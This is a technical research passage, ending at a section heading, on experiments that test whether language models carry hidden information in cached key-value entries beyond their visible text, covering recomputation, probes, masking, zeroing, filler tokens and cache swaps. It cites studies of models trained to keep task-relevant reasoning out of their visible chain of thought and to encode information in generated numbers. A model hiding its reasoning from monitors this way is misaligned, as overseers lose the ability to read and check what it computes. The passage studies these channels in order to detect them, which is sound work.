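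Two faults in the set-up can distort the comparison. In *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Penaloza, Malenfant and colleagues (2026) trained agents with kept and with recomputed entries. They note that a fresh prefill normally resets position numbers too. They also found that some entries in the kept arm were being recomputed. Their serving software, vLLM, saved entries for reuse in groups of 16 tokens and left an incomplete last group unsaved. If the next request evicted text that those last tokens should have attended to, their entries were recomputed without it. Performance was substantially worse until they padded each output to a multiple of 16 tokens.

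### What 15 points means on 30 problems

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the normal arm scored 66.1 percent and the restart arm 50.8 percent. Kontonis and colleagues sampled 64 answers per problem for the normal arm and 8 for the restart arm. The 15.3-point difference equals about 4.6 problems out of 30. Each problem's score is a success rate, so about five problems could have gone from always right to always wrong, or the model could have become a little less reliable on most problems. The Memento model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once in 64 attempts. Its scores on the other three were already zero and could not fall, so the average loss on those 27 was at least 17 points.

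If we treat every answer as independent, the standard error is 1.1 points for the normal arm (1,920 answers), 3.2 for the restart arm (240 answers) and 3.4 for the difference between them. The drop is about 4.5 times the standard error of the difference, so sampling luck is unlikely to explain the result on these 30 problems. The same formula reproduces the error figures in the paper's main results, although the paper describes them as standard errors of the per-problem averages, which would usually be larger.

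Generalizing to other problems requires a paired estimate. Let $d_i$ be the success rate on problem $i$ in the normal arm minus its success rate in the restart arm. The standard error of the average difference is

$$\frac{s_d}{\sqrt{30}},$$

where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the 30 differences. The two overall accuracies don't determine $s_d$. If it is 25 points, the standard error is 4.6 and the drop is 3.4 standard errors. If it is 40 points, the standard error is 7.3 and the drop only 2.1 standard errors. Calculating the real figure takes 60 numbers, one success rate per problem in each arm. More problems would help as well: the main evaluation of Memento used 366 competition problems, and with that many even an $s_d$ of 40 would give a standard error of 2.1 points.

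The experiment had no arm that prefilled the summaries with their blocks in view, so it did not measure the noise floor. The omission probably matters little for a drop this large, because averaging over several answers per problem reduces the effect of rounding.

### Reading a passcode from the entries

To find out what the summary entries contain, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into one block of a real reasoning trace. They left the rest of the text unchanged, so no summary's wording depended on the passcode. They then ran the trace through the model with each block masked after its summary. A probe, which is a small separate network, was trained to predict the digits from the keys and values at a summary's positions. The training and validation data shared no passcodes, so the probe could not rely on memorizing them. The table gives the share of digits the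 probe predicted correctly.

| Entries given to the probe | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the block with the passcode | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Next summary, which cannot attend to that block | 26.7% | 23.0% |
| Summary written before that block | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Chance | 10% | 10% |

The next summary can hold the passcode only because it attended to the summary before it, whose cache entries already held traces of the block. An even earlier summary, which cannot contain the passcode, serves as a control, and the probe did no better than chance on it.

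Upper layers held more of the signal. For the next summary, the probe scored 10.8 percent on the fourth layer and 26.5 percent on the last in Qwen3-8B, and 12.8 and 22.4 percent in Qwen3-32B. This fits the rule that an entry can affect only higher layers, because the passcode has to move from the block to its summary and then to the next one, and it has few chances to do so by the fourth layer. The post for Microsoft says that the leakage grows with model capacity. The figures support this for the block's own summary, but for the next summary the larger model scored lower on the last layer.

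Kontonis and colleagues repeated the test on a toy transformer with four layers and 810,000 parameters. Its training sequences had ten blocks, each with five random digits followed by a running total. A probe on the last layer recovered 26.2 percent of a block's digits one block later, 21.4 percent two blocks later and about 13 percent seven blocks later. Leakage stayed between 17 and 19 percent during training while the model's accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent. They conclude that the channel comes from the architecture, not from learning.

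The toy result is weaker than it looks because the running totals appear to be the visible summaries. Subtracting one total from the next gives the sum of a block's digits. Someone who knows only the sum of five random digits can guess each digit correctly at most 16 percent of the time. The visible text could therefore explain the signal at seven blocks and most of the 17 to 19 percent, but not the 26.2 percent. The passcode experiments on Qwen3 do not have this problem.

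A successful probe shows that a digit can be read from the entries, but the model may not use it. The passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics problem, and the probe learned from thousands of labelled examples. The probe also had two hidden layers (the Microsoft post calls the probes linear), so it could extract information from a form that the model's own attention might be unable to use. The restart experiment shows that changing the entries changes accuracy, but it does not identify what they held. Probing for an intermediate value that the block contains and the summary omits would connect the two experiments better. If lost information causes the drop, restarting should reduce accuracy most on problems where later steps need that value.

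### Lost information or unfamiliar entries

Kontonis and colleagues attribute the whole 15.3-point drop to information missing from the recomputed entries, but some of the drop may come from giving the model unfamiliar input. During training, they masked each block only after its summary was complete, so later tokens always read summary entries computed while the block was visible. The restart arm uses entries of a kind absent from that training, which could lower the score even if the old entries held nothing useful.

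The original Qwen3-8B would have handled the recomputed entries normally, because they come from prefilling a problem and some notes, as with any prompt. But the Memento version was trained further in two stages, each with five passes over 31,000 traces, and it may have come to rely on features that only block-informed entries have.

Three controls could separate the explanations.

| Control | Result if the drop is lost information | Result if the drop is damage |
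|---|---|---|
| Train another model on recomputed summary entries and test it on the same kind | Accuracy stays near 51% | Accuracy returns to about 66% |
| Prefill the summaries after an irrelevant block, then evict that block | Accuracy stays near 51% or falls further | Accuracy rises towards 66% |
| Recompute only some of the entries | Accuracy falls when the recomputed entries held needed results | Accuracy falls whichever entries change, perhaps below 51% |

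When training on recomputed entries, each summary must appear twice in the training sequence, because the model still has to write it with the block in view. The model learns to write the first copy, and later tokens attend only to the second, which is encoded without the block. If accuracy recovers, the model may have learned to write fuller summaries that state information the entries used to carry. Giving both models the same fixed summaries would rule this out.

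The irrelevant-block control uses a reasoning block of the same token length from another problem. The summary entries then come from a context that contains a block, as in training, but one that doesn't help solve the problem. The irrelevant block may leave misleading traces in them, so a recovery in accuracy would be stronger evidence than a failure to recover. Prefilling after the correct block should bring accuracy back to about 66 percent. If it doesn't, the recomputation itself is faulty.

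Partial recomputation is easy to get wrong because a rebuilt entry can pick up old information from the entries it reads. In *QCFuse* (2026), a system for serving retrieved documents, a recomputed token reads new entries where earlier positions have them and old entries everywhere else. In Memento, recomputing one summary while keeping the entries of the summary before it would therefore reintroduce traces of the earlier block. To remove every trace of one block, the researcher has to recompute its summary without it, then recompute each later summary with that summary's own block in view. Another option is to mix layers from two complete caches. If the information that matters is in the layers where the probes found the passcode, taking only the upper layers from the restarted cache should reproduce most of the drop.

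### Evidence from other models

In experiments without Memento's training, familiarity can favour the recomputed entries. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, fed long prompts to five open-weight models while keeping only the latest 512 cache entries. In the comparison arm, they prefilled the last 512 tokens from scratch, as with an ordinary short prompt. None of the models had extra training for the experiment, so the retained entries were the unusual input. Each prompt introduced a secret code with a phrase such as "The secret code is defined by the following identifier:", continued with filler, and ended with a request for the code. The models chose among four candidates, so chance was 25 percent.

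When the code was the first token of the final 512, the phrase that identified it as the secret was already outside the window. The models averaged 95.8 percent with retained entries and 40.2 percent with recomputed ones. DeLise and Cromelin then moved the code itself outside the window. With the code ten tokens beyond the edge, Muse Glimmer still scored 96 percent and Mistral 7B 89 percent, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 56 percent and two small Qwen models were near chance. The published designs of Glimmer and Mistral include sliding attention windows, which may have helped them, but the models differ in many other ways.

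Damage from recomputation cannot explain these results, because the prefilled window was an ordinary prompt that no longer contained what the model needed. The task also avoids the weakness of a probe, since the model itself had to use the surviving information. Failure is harder to interpret because, as DeLise and Cromelin warn, a retained entry may hold information about the code that the model can't use to answer the question. Zhou and colleagues' models, which lost accuracy on historical questions after recomputation, had no special training either. *KV-Repurpose* (2026) reports that the effect appeared by accident during the development of a test bed for cache reuse. A name given before a cached passage could sometimes be reproduced later, even though only the passage's entries had been stored.

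These experiments show that leftover state exists and that models can use it without special training. They don't establish how much of Memento's 15.3 points it accounts for, because they tested recall of facts missing from the visible text, whereas a Memento summary is supposed to contain everything the next step needs.

The closest example of a model trained on recomputed entries comes from Penaloza and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen models on text games and software tasks, with a separate run for each way of handling the cache. For most strategies for shortening the context, the final scores with kept and recomputed entries were within error. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bug fixes, a model trained with recomputed entries scored 53.4 percent, compared with 52.7 percent for one with kept entries and a different rule for dropping text, and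 51.5 percent for one with the full context. A model that trains on recomputed entries can evidently do well on such tasks without leftover state. This makes the unfamiliarity explanation more plausible for Memento but does not settle the matter. Several of the strategies keep recent turns word for word, which leaves less for hidden traces to add, and the researchers trained only one model per condition on the software tasks and on one of the two games.

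The same paper shows that training can also strengthen the channel. The researchers assigned the model a fruit, had it write a series of numbers, evicted the assignment from the cache and asked which of five fruits it had been. After reinforcement learning, recall rose to 100 percent when the model wrote enough number tokens, but was unreliable with 16 or 32. The model also learned to answer "television" when that was the assigned object, although the question listed only fruits. A recomputation arm would make the result easier to interpret, because a model rewarded for recall could learn to encode the object in the numbers it writes. Recomputation would preserve such a code but remove state left over from the assignment.

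### Passages encoded separately

Some systems that answer questions from retrieved documents give further evidence on unfamiliar entries, because they save time by encoding each passage separately and joining the stored entries when a question arrives. *KVEraser* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with deleting a span from a processed text. Separately encoded entries lack context from the passages before them, while the entries after a deleted span still carry information from the deleted text.

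Joining the stored entries unchanged lowers accuracy, which both *SIFT* (2026) and *From Prefix Cache to Fusion RAG Cache* (2026) attribute to the missing attention between passages. Recomputing some of the entries recovers much of the lost accuracy. *CacheBlend* (2024) compares old and new entries in the first layer, picks the roughly 20 percent of tokens that differ most, and recomputes only those in the later layers. It reports a negligible drop in quality on four datasets and three models. A newer method, *KVFocus* (2026), however, lost 18 percent of quality on average compared with full recomputation, though it produced the first token 2.2 times sooner.

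*KVFocus* chooses tokens by how much their entries have changed and how strongly later text attends to them, because repairing a changed entry that later tokens barely attend to does not improve the answer. Similarly, in Memento, a large difference between a summary's kept and recomputed entries would not show that the difference affects the answer.

Li and colleagues found that recomputing a short stretch after a deleted span was insufficient, and that keeping all the later entries unchanged could fail completely. They treat recomputing everything after the span as the exact standard. They tested a frozen model that had not been trained on kept entries, so the fully recomputed cache was the ordinary one for that model.

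Training experiments bear on the unfamiliarity objection more directly. *Towards Generalization of Block Attention via Automatic Segmentation and Block Distillation* (2026) confirmed an earlier finding that models cannot handle separately encoded passages without training. *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling* (2024) fine-tunes models to read such passages. The passages still cannot attend to one another after this training, so any improvement comes without restoring the missing context. That suggests that part of the original loss came from unfamiliarity, although the model may also learn to compare the passages later, when it reads the question. *CacheRepair* (2026) leaves the model frozen and trains a separate network to correct the entries, which also improves the answers. This improvement could come from restoring missing context or from reducing unfamiliarity, since corrected entries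 are both more informative and more like those the model normally processes.

Unfamiliar cache entries themselves hurt performance in these systems, so the 15.3 points are better read as an upper estimate of how much leftover state contributed to Memento's accuracy on the AIME.

### Why hidden computation survives recomputation

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas et al., 2025) writes the cache as a deterministic function $f$ of the text. In that notation, the normal arm keeps the summary's entries in $f(h,y)$, where $h$ is the evicted block and $y$ is the summary. The restart arm replaces them with $f(y)$, which still contains whatever the model computes from $y$ alone.

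In the number-base example, the summary gives 21 and 49 as the valid bases, and the answer is their sum, 70. Suppose the model already adds them while processing the summary, so that the cache entries hold 70 even though 70 doesn't appear in the summary. In the restart arm, the model processes the same summary and stores 70 again, so the test shows no difference. If the summary had said only that there were two valid bases, the 70 could have come only from the block, and recomputation would have removed it.

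The restart arm's 50.8 percent may therefore depend on any amount of hidden computation. To detect that computation, a researcher has to stop later tokens from using the cache entries that hold its result and keep the model from rebuilding them.

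## Deleting, masking and blanking cached entries

Researchers can ablate cache entries in several ways, and each has side effects that can look like the loss of hidden information.

### What each operation changes

A researcher masks an entry by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax. This makes the entry's weight zero and scales up the other weights so that they sum to 1. Deleting the entry has the same effect on attention, as long as the remaining entries keep their position numbers.

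Zeroing works differently. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, zero the key and value of a single prompt word at every layer. They point out that a key of zeros produces a score of zero, not a weight of zero, so the position still takes a share of the attention and contributes nothing in return. Let $S$ be the set of zeroed positions, $s_j$ the scaled score of position $j$, and $Z=\sum_{j\notin S}e^{s_j}$ the total for the positions left alone. Because $e^0=1$, each zeroed position adds 1 to the softmax denominator, and

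$$\text{output with zeroing}=\frac{Z}{Z+|S|}\times\text{output with masking}.$$

If $Z$ is 20, zeroing one entry shrinks the attention output by about 5 percent, but zeroing 100 entries shrinks it to a sixth.

Blanking fills the same slots with entries computed from neutral text, so later tokens still have ordinary keys and values to attend to. A researcher can also intervene earlier, by restricting what a span can attend to while the model computes the span's entries. Later tokens can still attend to the span, but its entries depend only on the text that the mask leaves visible.

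| Operation | What later tokens get from the span | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting | Nothing | Traces of the span in later entries; position numbers only if the researcher preserves them |
| Masking | Nothing | The stored vectors, all position numbers, and traces in later entries |
| Zeroing | No content, though the span still takes up attention | Position numbers and traces in later entries |
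| Blanking | The content of neutral text | Position numbers, the ordinary form of a prompt, and traces in later entries |
| Blocking what the span reads | Entries computed without the blocked text | The span's own words, and later tokens' direct access to the blocked text |

The traces remain only if the model computed the later entries before the ablation began. Zhou and colleagues applied their masks when the question arrived, so the records after the masked one kept their old entries. In their task where a later record takes its unit from an earlier one, Qwen3-32B still gave complete answers to 36 of 60 questions when the earlier record was masked, but to 3 when that record was deleted and the cache recomputed. The model could sometimes guess the unit from the kind of quantity, but it had that clue in both conditions.

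*Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026) also leaves such traces in place because, like Memento, it masks each stretch of scratch work only after the model has written a short outcome. Masking a span for every token that follows it prevents such traces from forming and amounts to recomputation at fixed positions.

### Zeros and neutral text

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues compared zeroing and blanking all of a prompt's cached entries. They tested four chat models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on 100 problems each from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and two Python benchmarks. For blanking, they kept the chat template (the fixed markers around a user's message) and replaced the message with enough repetitions of the letter "a" to match the original prompt's token count. They then replaced the prompt's entries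 in a chosen layer and every layer above it, either at the start of decoding or after the model had written some tokens.

Qwen3-4B has 36 layers, numbered from 0, and solved 90 percent of the GSM8K problems without intervention. At the start of decoding, the researchers replaced the cached entries in layers 30 and up. Accuracy was 88 percent with entries from neutral text and 48 percent with zeros. Replacing the entries in layers 27 and up with zeros reduced accuracy to 1 percent.

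The blanked entries held none of the problem's content either, so losing that content cannot explain the drop to 48 percent. A collapse after zeroing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost information it needed. When entries from layer 27 up were zeroed, the model fell into loops such as "The original cost of the dog dog dog", which supports this. The formula above suggests why. When the model processes its first generated token, the entries for every other position in the altered layers are zero. If the prompt has 100 tokens and the new token's score for itself is 2, then $Z$ is about 7.4 and the attention output is about 7 percent of what masking would give, in nine layers at once.

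Zero is also not a neutral value for most quantities inside a network. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places ablations on a scale defined by a pair of opposite inputs, such as a true and a false version of a statement. The ordinary value is +1, the opposite input's value is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If a neuron's activation is 4 for the true statement and 2 for the false one, the midpoint is 3. Setting the activation to 0 then puts it at −3 on the scale, which reverses and triples the signal instead of removing it.

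Errors after blanking look more like lost content. With neutral entries from layer 27 up, Qwen3-4B treated a 30 percent discount as 10 percent and answered 90 dollars instead of 70, and in another problem it changed the characters' names. When the replacement came after 25 tokens, the model solved 87 percent of the problems. With zeros, it reached that level only when the replacement came after about 170 tokens. That late recovery may mean little, because the paper gives a median length of 147 tokens for this task. If that figure refers to the answers, more than half were finished before the replacement.

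Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that task content is dispensable in the upper layers. This applies only to the upper-layer cache entries, since new tokens could still read the real prompt in the layers below the cutoff. A null result from the upper layers therefore does not rule out a channel in the lower layers. The study also does not establish which part of the template the model needs, such as the role markers or the first tokens.

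The replacement text has to be neutral, because entries from text that is merely unrelated bring in their own content and turn the ablation into a swap. In a separate test on Python problems, the researchers replaced the cached entries from layer 12 up, after 15 tokens, with entries from prompts for other tasks. The model was supposed to sort coordinates by distance with merge sort, and the replacement entries came from a request to sort email addresses by domain with bubble sort. It wrote a function with the right name that used bubble sort and split its inputs at the "@" sign. For a row of dots after a question, a suitable blank would be the entries of the same dots after a contentless question of equal length.

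Deleting text can lower a model's accuracy even when the text's content doesn't matter. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained Qwen3-235B to reason about two questions in turn, rewarding correct answers to the second and penalizing any material relevant to it in the reasoning about the first. Deleting the first piece of reasoning lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5 to 94.4 percent, as would be expected if that reasoning contained a hidden message. But replacing it with a single random token fully restored accuracy.

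### Filler that cannot read the question

The same paper contains the clearest test of blocking what a span may read. Baherwani and colleagues placed a fixed sequence of about 100 filler tokens, such as the numbers from 1 upwards, between a question and its answer, and prevented the model from writing out reasoning. On four-digit multiplication without worked examples, counting filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3 to 60.9 percent. When they used a mask to stop the filler from reading all earlier context, including the question, accuracy was 60.7 percent.

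With that mask in place, the filler's entries depend only on the filler, so they are identical for every problem and cannot hold a partial product of the two numbers in the question. The gain remained, so a gain from filler does not prove hidden computation about the problem. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or that the shift in positions may help. *Reading Between the Dots* reports a large change in attention in DeepSeek V3, where filler cut the attention from the answer position to the question from 15.8 percent to 3 or 4 percent at one layer.

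Filler can also cue a model to produce a particular kind of output. Lists of animal names made another model, Qwen3.5-397B, stop using the short answer format, and its accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6 percent to nearly zero. Other filler could plausibly improve accuracy for equally superficial reasons.

The accuracy figures alone are weak evidence. With 1,000 problems per condition, the standard error of a difference between two independent runs is about 2.2 points, and the gain was 3.6 points. Pairing the problems could reduce that error. In a second set of runs, the baseline was about 42 percent instead of 57, and four runs with unmasked counting filler scored between 47.2 and 50.8 percent. Blocking all earlier context did not reduce the gain in that set either (47.2 percent unmasked, 48.8 masked), but the unmasked scores vary too much to rank masks whose effects differ by one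 or two points. The log-probability gain in the first set is more convincing, at 0.630 nats without the mask and 0.641 with it.

The result shows that this gain does not require the model to use filler to work on the problem, though the model may still do so when the filler is unmasked. The test covered only one model, one task and one kind of filler. Cache swaps in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 have shown that filler entries can carry information specific to a problem.

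A simpler test, which needs no access to the cache, is to put the filler before the question, so that its cached entries can't depend on the question. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 71.8 percent on the multiplication task without filler, 80.7 percent with the word "pause" repeated after the question, and 73.4 percent with the same filler before it. On arithmetic problems with several steps, filler after the question raised the score by 6.7 points, while filler before it lowered the score by 1.6. This suggests that Opus 4.5, unlike Qwen3-235B, gains mainly when the filler can attend to the question. But putting the filler first also removes the gap between question and answer, so the test doesn't rule out an effect of position.

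Baherwani and colleagues also compared two kinds of filler on a task in which Qwen3-235B counts the variables in a piece of code. Animal names helped considerably and Fibonacci numbers only a little. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens kept most of the benefit, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone, so the early filler positions appear to matter most.

They then copied the hidden vectors at all filler positions from a run with animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. Copying at the bottom layer, which is nearly the same as changing the words, recovered 95 percent of the difference in accuracy. Copying at layer 30 recovered all of it, at layer 60 only 40 percent, and at layer 70 or above none. A copy at layer 30 leaves the Fibonacci entries below that layer in place, so those entries apparently don't lower accuracy. The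 entries that account for the difference are therefore probably between layers 30 and 70 of the model's 94. The activations there may still steer later computation without containing its result, as Baherwani and colleagues caution about the early layers.

### Control masks

Almost any ablation changes the output a little. Jiang and colleagues deleted single words from the context and found that removing even trivial ones could change the most probable next word. In one example, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4 to 8.5 percent, so that "significant", at 12.1 percent, overtook it. Human annotators reviewed 150 words that the model had classified as irrelevant even though removing them changed its prediction, and agreed that 87 percent were superfluous. Zeroing one such word in the prompt even raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by up to 8.9 points.

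Zhou and colleagues controlled for such side effects on stories of about 32,000 tokens in which people carry objects from place to place. Masking all but each person's last movement reduced three models' correct answers by 17 to 25 per 100 questions about where an object had been. Masking the same number of tokens in unrelated parts of the text changed the count by at most three, so the loss clearly came from what the masked sentences said.

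Zhou and colleagues used text detectors to choose which outdated records to mask. The apparent effect of this masking disappeared when they compared it with masking randomly chosen records at the same rate. In 14 comparisons on natural text, the detectors' choices had no clear advantage.

The control should also match the span's distance from the tokens that follow. *StepKV* (2026) removed whole steps from the cache of an AI agent, a model that works through a task by calling tools. Removing the step immediately before the current one did the most damage, and removing the step before that did less. A control taken from much earlier in the context could therefore make any recent span seem unusually important.

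Narrowing the mask is often more informative than adding a second control. When Zhou and colleagues masked only the old number in the task with units, instead of the whole record, all eight models answered every question correctly. The losses under the wider mask therefore came from hiding the unit. On questions about the history of Wikipedia articles, masking every earlier version lowered two models' scores by 54.3 and 44.4 points, while masking only the passages that had changed lowered them by 2.1 and 2.8.

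Many of those lost answers were unfinished. Masking every earlier version raised the share of answers that hit the token limit from 11.8 to 40.7 percent in one model and from 18.9 to 64.4 percent in the other. Researchers should count unfinished answers separately from wrong ones, because a model that doesn't stop before the limit may still have the information it needed.

### Suppressing one sentence at a time

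Masks can also test individual sentences in a chain of thought. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 reasoning traces from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, averaging 144 sentences each. For each sentence, they blocked all later tokens from attending to it, in every layer and head, and fed the model the rest of the same text. They then measured how much the model's predictions for each later sentence changed.

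They checked the method against resampling. They returned to the point just before a sentence, generated 100 continuations, and kept those in which the model replaced the sentence with one that had a different meaning. They then measured how often each later sentence still appeared in some form. Resampling includes indirect effects, because a different sentence can change everything after it. Suppression isolates the direct effect by keeping the later text fixed.

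The suppression and resampling measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 traces, with an average rank correlation of 0.20 (95 percent interval 0.12 to 0.27). For sentences fewer than five apart, the average was 0.34. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that the measures capture partly different things and that resampling is noisy. The agreement suggests that suppression picks up real dependencies, but it is too weak for one method to replace the other. Bogdan and colleagues also warn that suppression gives the model input unlike anything in its training.

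*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) instead deletes each sentence from the text and runs the whole model again. On GSM8K, the resulting importance scores matched the behaviour of four reasoning models better than scores from sentence masking did, by up to 15 to 30 percent depending on the model. Deletion avoids an artificial attention pattern, but it shifts the position of every token after the deleted sentence.

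Neither method shows whether a sentence matters because of its words or because of something hidden in its entries. In one trace, the model converts the hexadecimal number 66666 to 419,430 in decimal, and suppressing that sentence strongly affected later sentences that check the conversion, as any reader would expect. An unexpected link, such as a strong effect from a sentence unrelated to the later step, is a better candidate for a hidden channel. A researcher could then recompute or swap that sentence's entries while keeping its words the same.

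### How an ablation can miss a channel

Ablating cached entries can have little effect even if later tokens normally use them, because other parts of the model may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers and saw another layer compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that models also compensate when individual attention heads are ablated on ordinary text, although the effect is noisy and incomplete.

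Ahmad and colleagues argue that such components do not react to the damage at all. They are counterweights, which oppose a signal during normal operation and oppose it less when it weakens. For a component $r$ later in the network, they model the contribution to the output as

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the position on their scale, $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 candidate components in four models, 68 responded to the signal in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. To take an invented case, suppose that a span adds 5 nats in favour of the right answer and a counterweight takes back 2 of them. Ablating the span costs only 3 nats, because the counterweight's opposition disappears too. The experiments altered parts of the network and not cache entries, but a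 mask leaves later components free to respond in the same way. Since the compensation is usually partial, it is more likely to shrink an effect than to hide it completely.

When several positions hold the same information, blocking only one of them may show no effect. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, studied a small transformer that reasons in six continuous vectors between a start marker and an end marker. On problems that it normally solved, blocking the answer position's access to all six vectors and both markers reduced accuracy to 3.8 percent. They then made one position at a time readable again. Restoring only the second vector brought accuracy back to 97 percent, only the third to 94 percent, and only the first to 87 percent. Blocking any one of these three would probably have had little effect, because another could supply the same value. Researchers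 should therefore ablate a whole group of positions first, then restore its members one by one.

Written reasoning is redundant too. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) removed steps from chains of thought for as long as the model still reached the right answer in at least four of five attempts. On average, 18 to 31 percent of the steps were enough, even though they had first discarded steps that gave away the answer and everything after the point where the reasoning was already sufficient. In most cases, removing steps in random order left only slightly more steps.

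The model can also recompute a lost value from the prompt. Qwen3-235B solved 57.3 percent of the multiplication problems without any filler, so deleting the filler could lower accuracy by only a few points on average, whatever its entries held. Nikankin and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping only questions the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without its reasoning. A similar filter here would keep questions the model usually solves with filler and usually fails without it. The attempts used for selection should be separate from those used in the test, because some questions will pass the filter by luck, and accuracy on them will fall on the next attempt even without an ablation.

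A stricter approach also masks the question from the answer tokens, so that the span is their only source of information about it. If the model still answers correctly, the span's entries must contain enough information to do so, though this may be only a copy of the question. A failure is inconclusive, because the model may be unable to handle such an unusual mask.

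## Swapping cached entries between matched runs

In a swap, the recipient run receives cached entries from a run on a donor problem. If those entries carry a hidden value that later tokens use, the recipient should answer as if the donor's value were its own. If the swap only damaged the computation, there would be no reason to expect that answer more than any other wrong one. An ablation is less specific, because it can show only that the model does worse without certain entries, and many kinds of damage have the same effect.

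Suppose a question has about 100 plausible answers and damage from the swap makes the model choose among them at random. The model would then give the donor's answer in about 5 of 500 pairs, so finding it in 65 would be strong evidence against damage. Real errors, however, cluster near the correct answer, because models often miss by one or two. The donor's and recipient's answers should therefore be far apart, and the researcher should check how often entries from an unrelated problem also produce the donor's answer.

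If a swap pulls the recipient towards the donor's answer, the cached entries must differ between problems in a way that later tokens use. Gains in accuracy from filler can't establish this, since Qwen3-235B gained even from filler that could not attend to the question.

For a row of dots between a question and its answer, the procedure is:

1. Write two problems that differ in one hidden value and have the same row of dots.
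2. Prefill both prompts and save both caches.
3. Copy the donor's entries for the dots into the recipient's cache at every layer, leaving the recipient's other entries in place.
4. Recompute the entries of any tokens between the dots and the answer, such as an "Answer:" label, because the model first computed them while reading the recipient's own dots.
5. Let the model answer, and compare the donor answer's rank or probability with its value before the swap.

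To check the code, the researcher can first copy in the recipient's own entries from a second prefill, which should not change the answer.

### A pair worked by hand

*Reading Between the Dots* includes sample questions about Elizabeth I of England, who died at 69, and the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard, who died at 42. Suppose the recipient question is "What is the age at which Elizabeth I of England died plus 40?", to which the answer is 109, and the donor's dots come from a question about Kierkegaard. The table gives the recipient's predicted answer for two versions of the donor question.

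| What later tokens take from the donor's dots | Donor question adds 40 | Donor question adds 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific to the problem | 109 | 109 |
| The age, 42 | 82 | 82 |
| The finished sum | 82 | 138 |
| The number to add | 109 | 165 |

When both questions add 40, an answer of 82 shows that something about Kierkegaard passed through the dots, but it could be his age or the finished sum. When the donor question adds 96 instead, the model should answer 82 if it used the age and 138 if it used the sum. The two names should have the same number of tokens, or the researcher will have to re-rotate the keys.

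Neither version shows whether the dots' entries hold the age or only the name. If they only identify Kierkegaard, the model could recall his age at the answer position and still reach 82. A value the model has to calculate is more informative. In one of the paper's sample problems, bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the question asks for 2 × cad − 29. The hidden value, cad, is 79 and the answer is 129. A donor run could set bec to 30, define cad as 3 × bec + 4, and ask for 3 × cad − 40, which makes cad 94 and the answer 242. After the swap, the recipient should answer 159 if the dots carry cad, 49 if they carry only bec, and 242 if they carry the donor's finished answer.

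### Filler results from 2023 to 2026

Filler is well suited to swaps because its text is the same in every problem, but early models made no use of it. *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found no benefit for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and Tamera Lanham had earlier obtained similar results with Claude. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that transformers can learn to use filler. After special training on synthetic tasks, its models did as well with filler as with a chain of thought on some of the tasks.

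Frontier models have since gained from filler without such training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer 907 mostly easy competition problems immediately. Adding the numbers 1 to 300 after each problem raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 45.2 to 51.0 percent, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still gained nothing. One reader suggested that mentioning extra space might make the model take more care. When Greenblatt announced the filler in the prompt but left it out, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8 percent, so the tokens themselves accounted for most of the gain. Repeating the problem works about as well as filler in the strongest models. Repeats also helped Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, which suggests that the ability appeared well before anyone reported it.

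Filler can greatly improve accuracy on questions that chain facts together, such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year equal to 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium?" In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt reports that filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46 to 60 percent on two-step questions and from 18 to 34 percent on three-step questions.

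The gains from filler also vary widely by task and model. Baherwani and colleagues tested counting filler on 13 models. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on multi-step arithmetic, whereas Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 points on multi-step arithmetic and only 1.0 on multiplication. GPT-5.5 already scored at least 98.5 percent on both tasks without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports that some smaller open models also gain on multiple-choice tests, though the best kind of filler differs by model. A swap experiment therefore needs a task on which the chosen model benefits from filler. The tasks may have to become harder, since *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) estimates that, without written reasoning, the model can do tasks that take people about 30 minutes.

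### Four tasks with a hidden value

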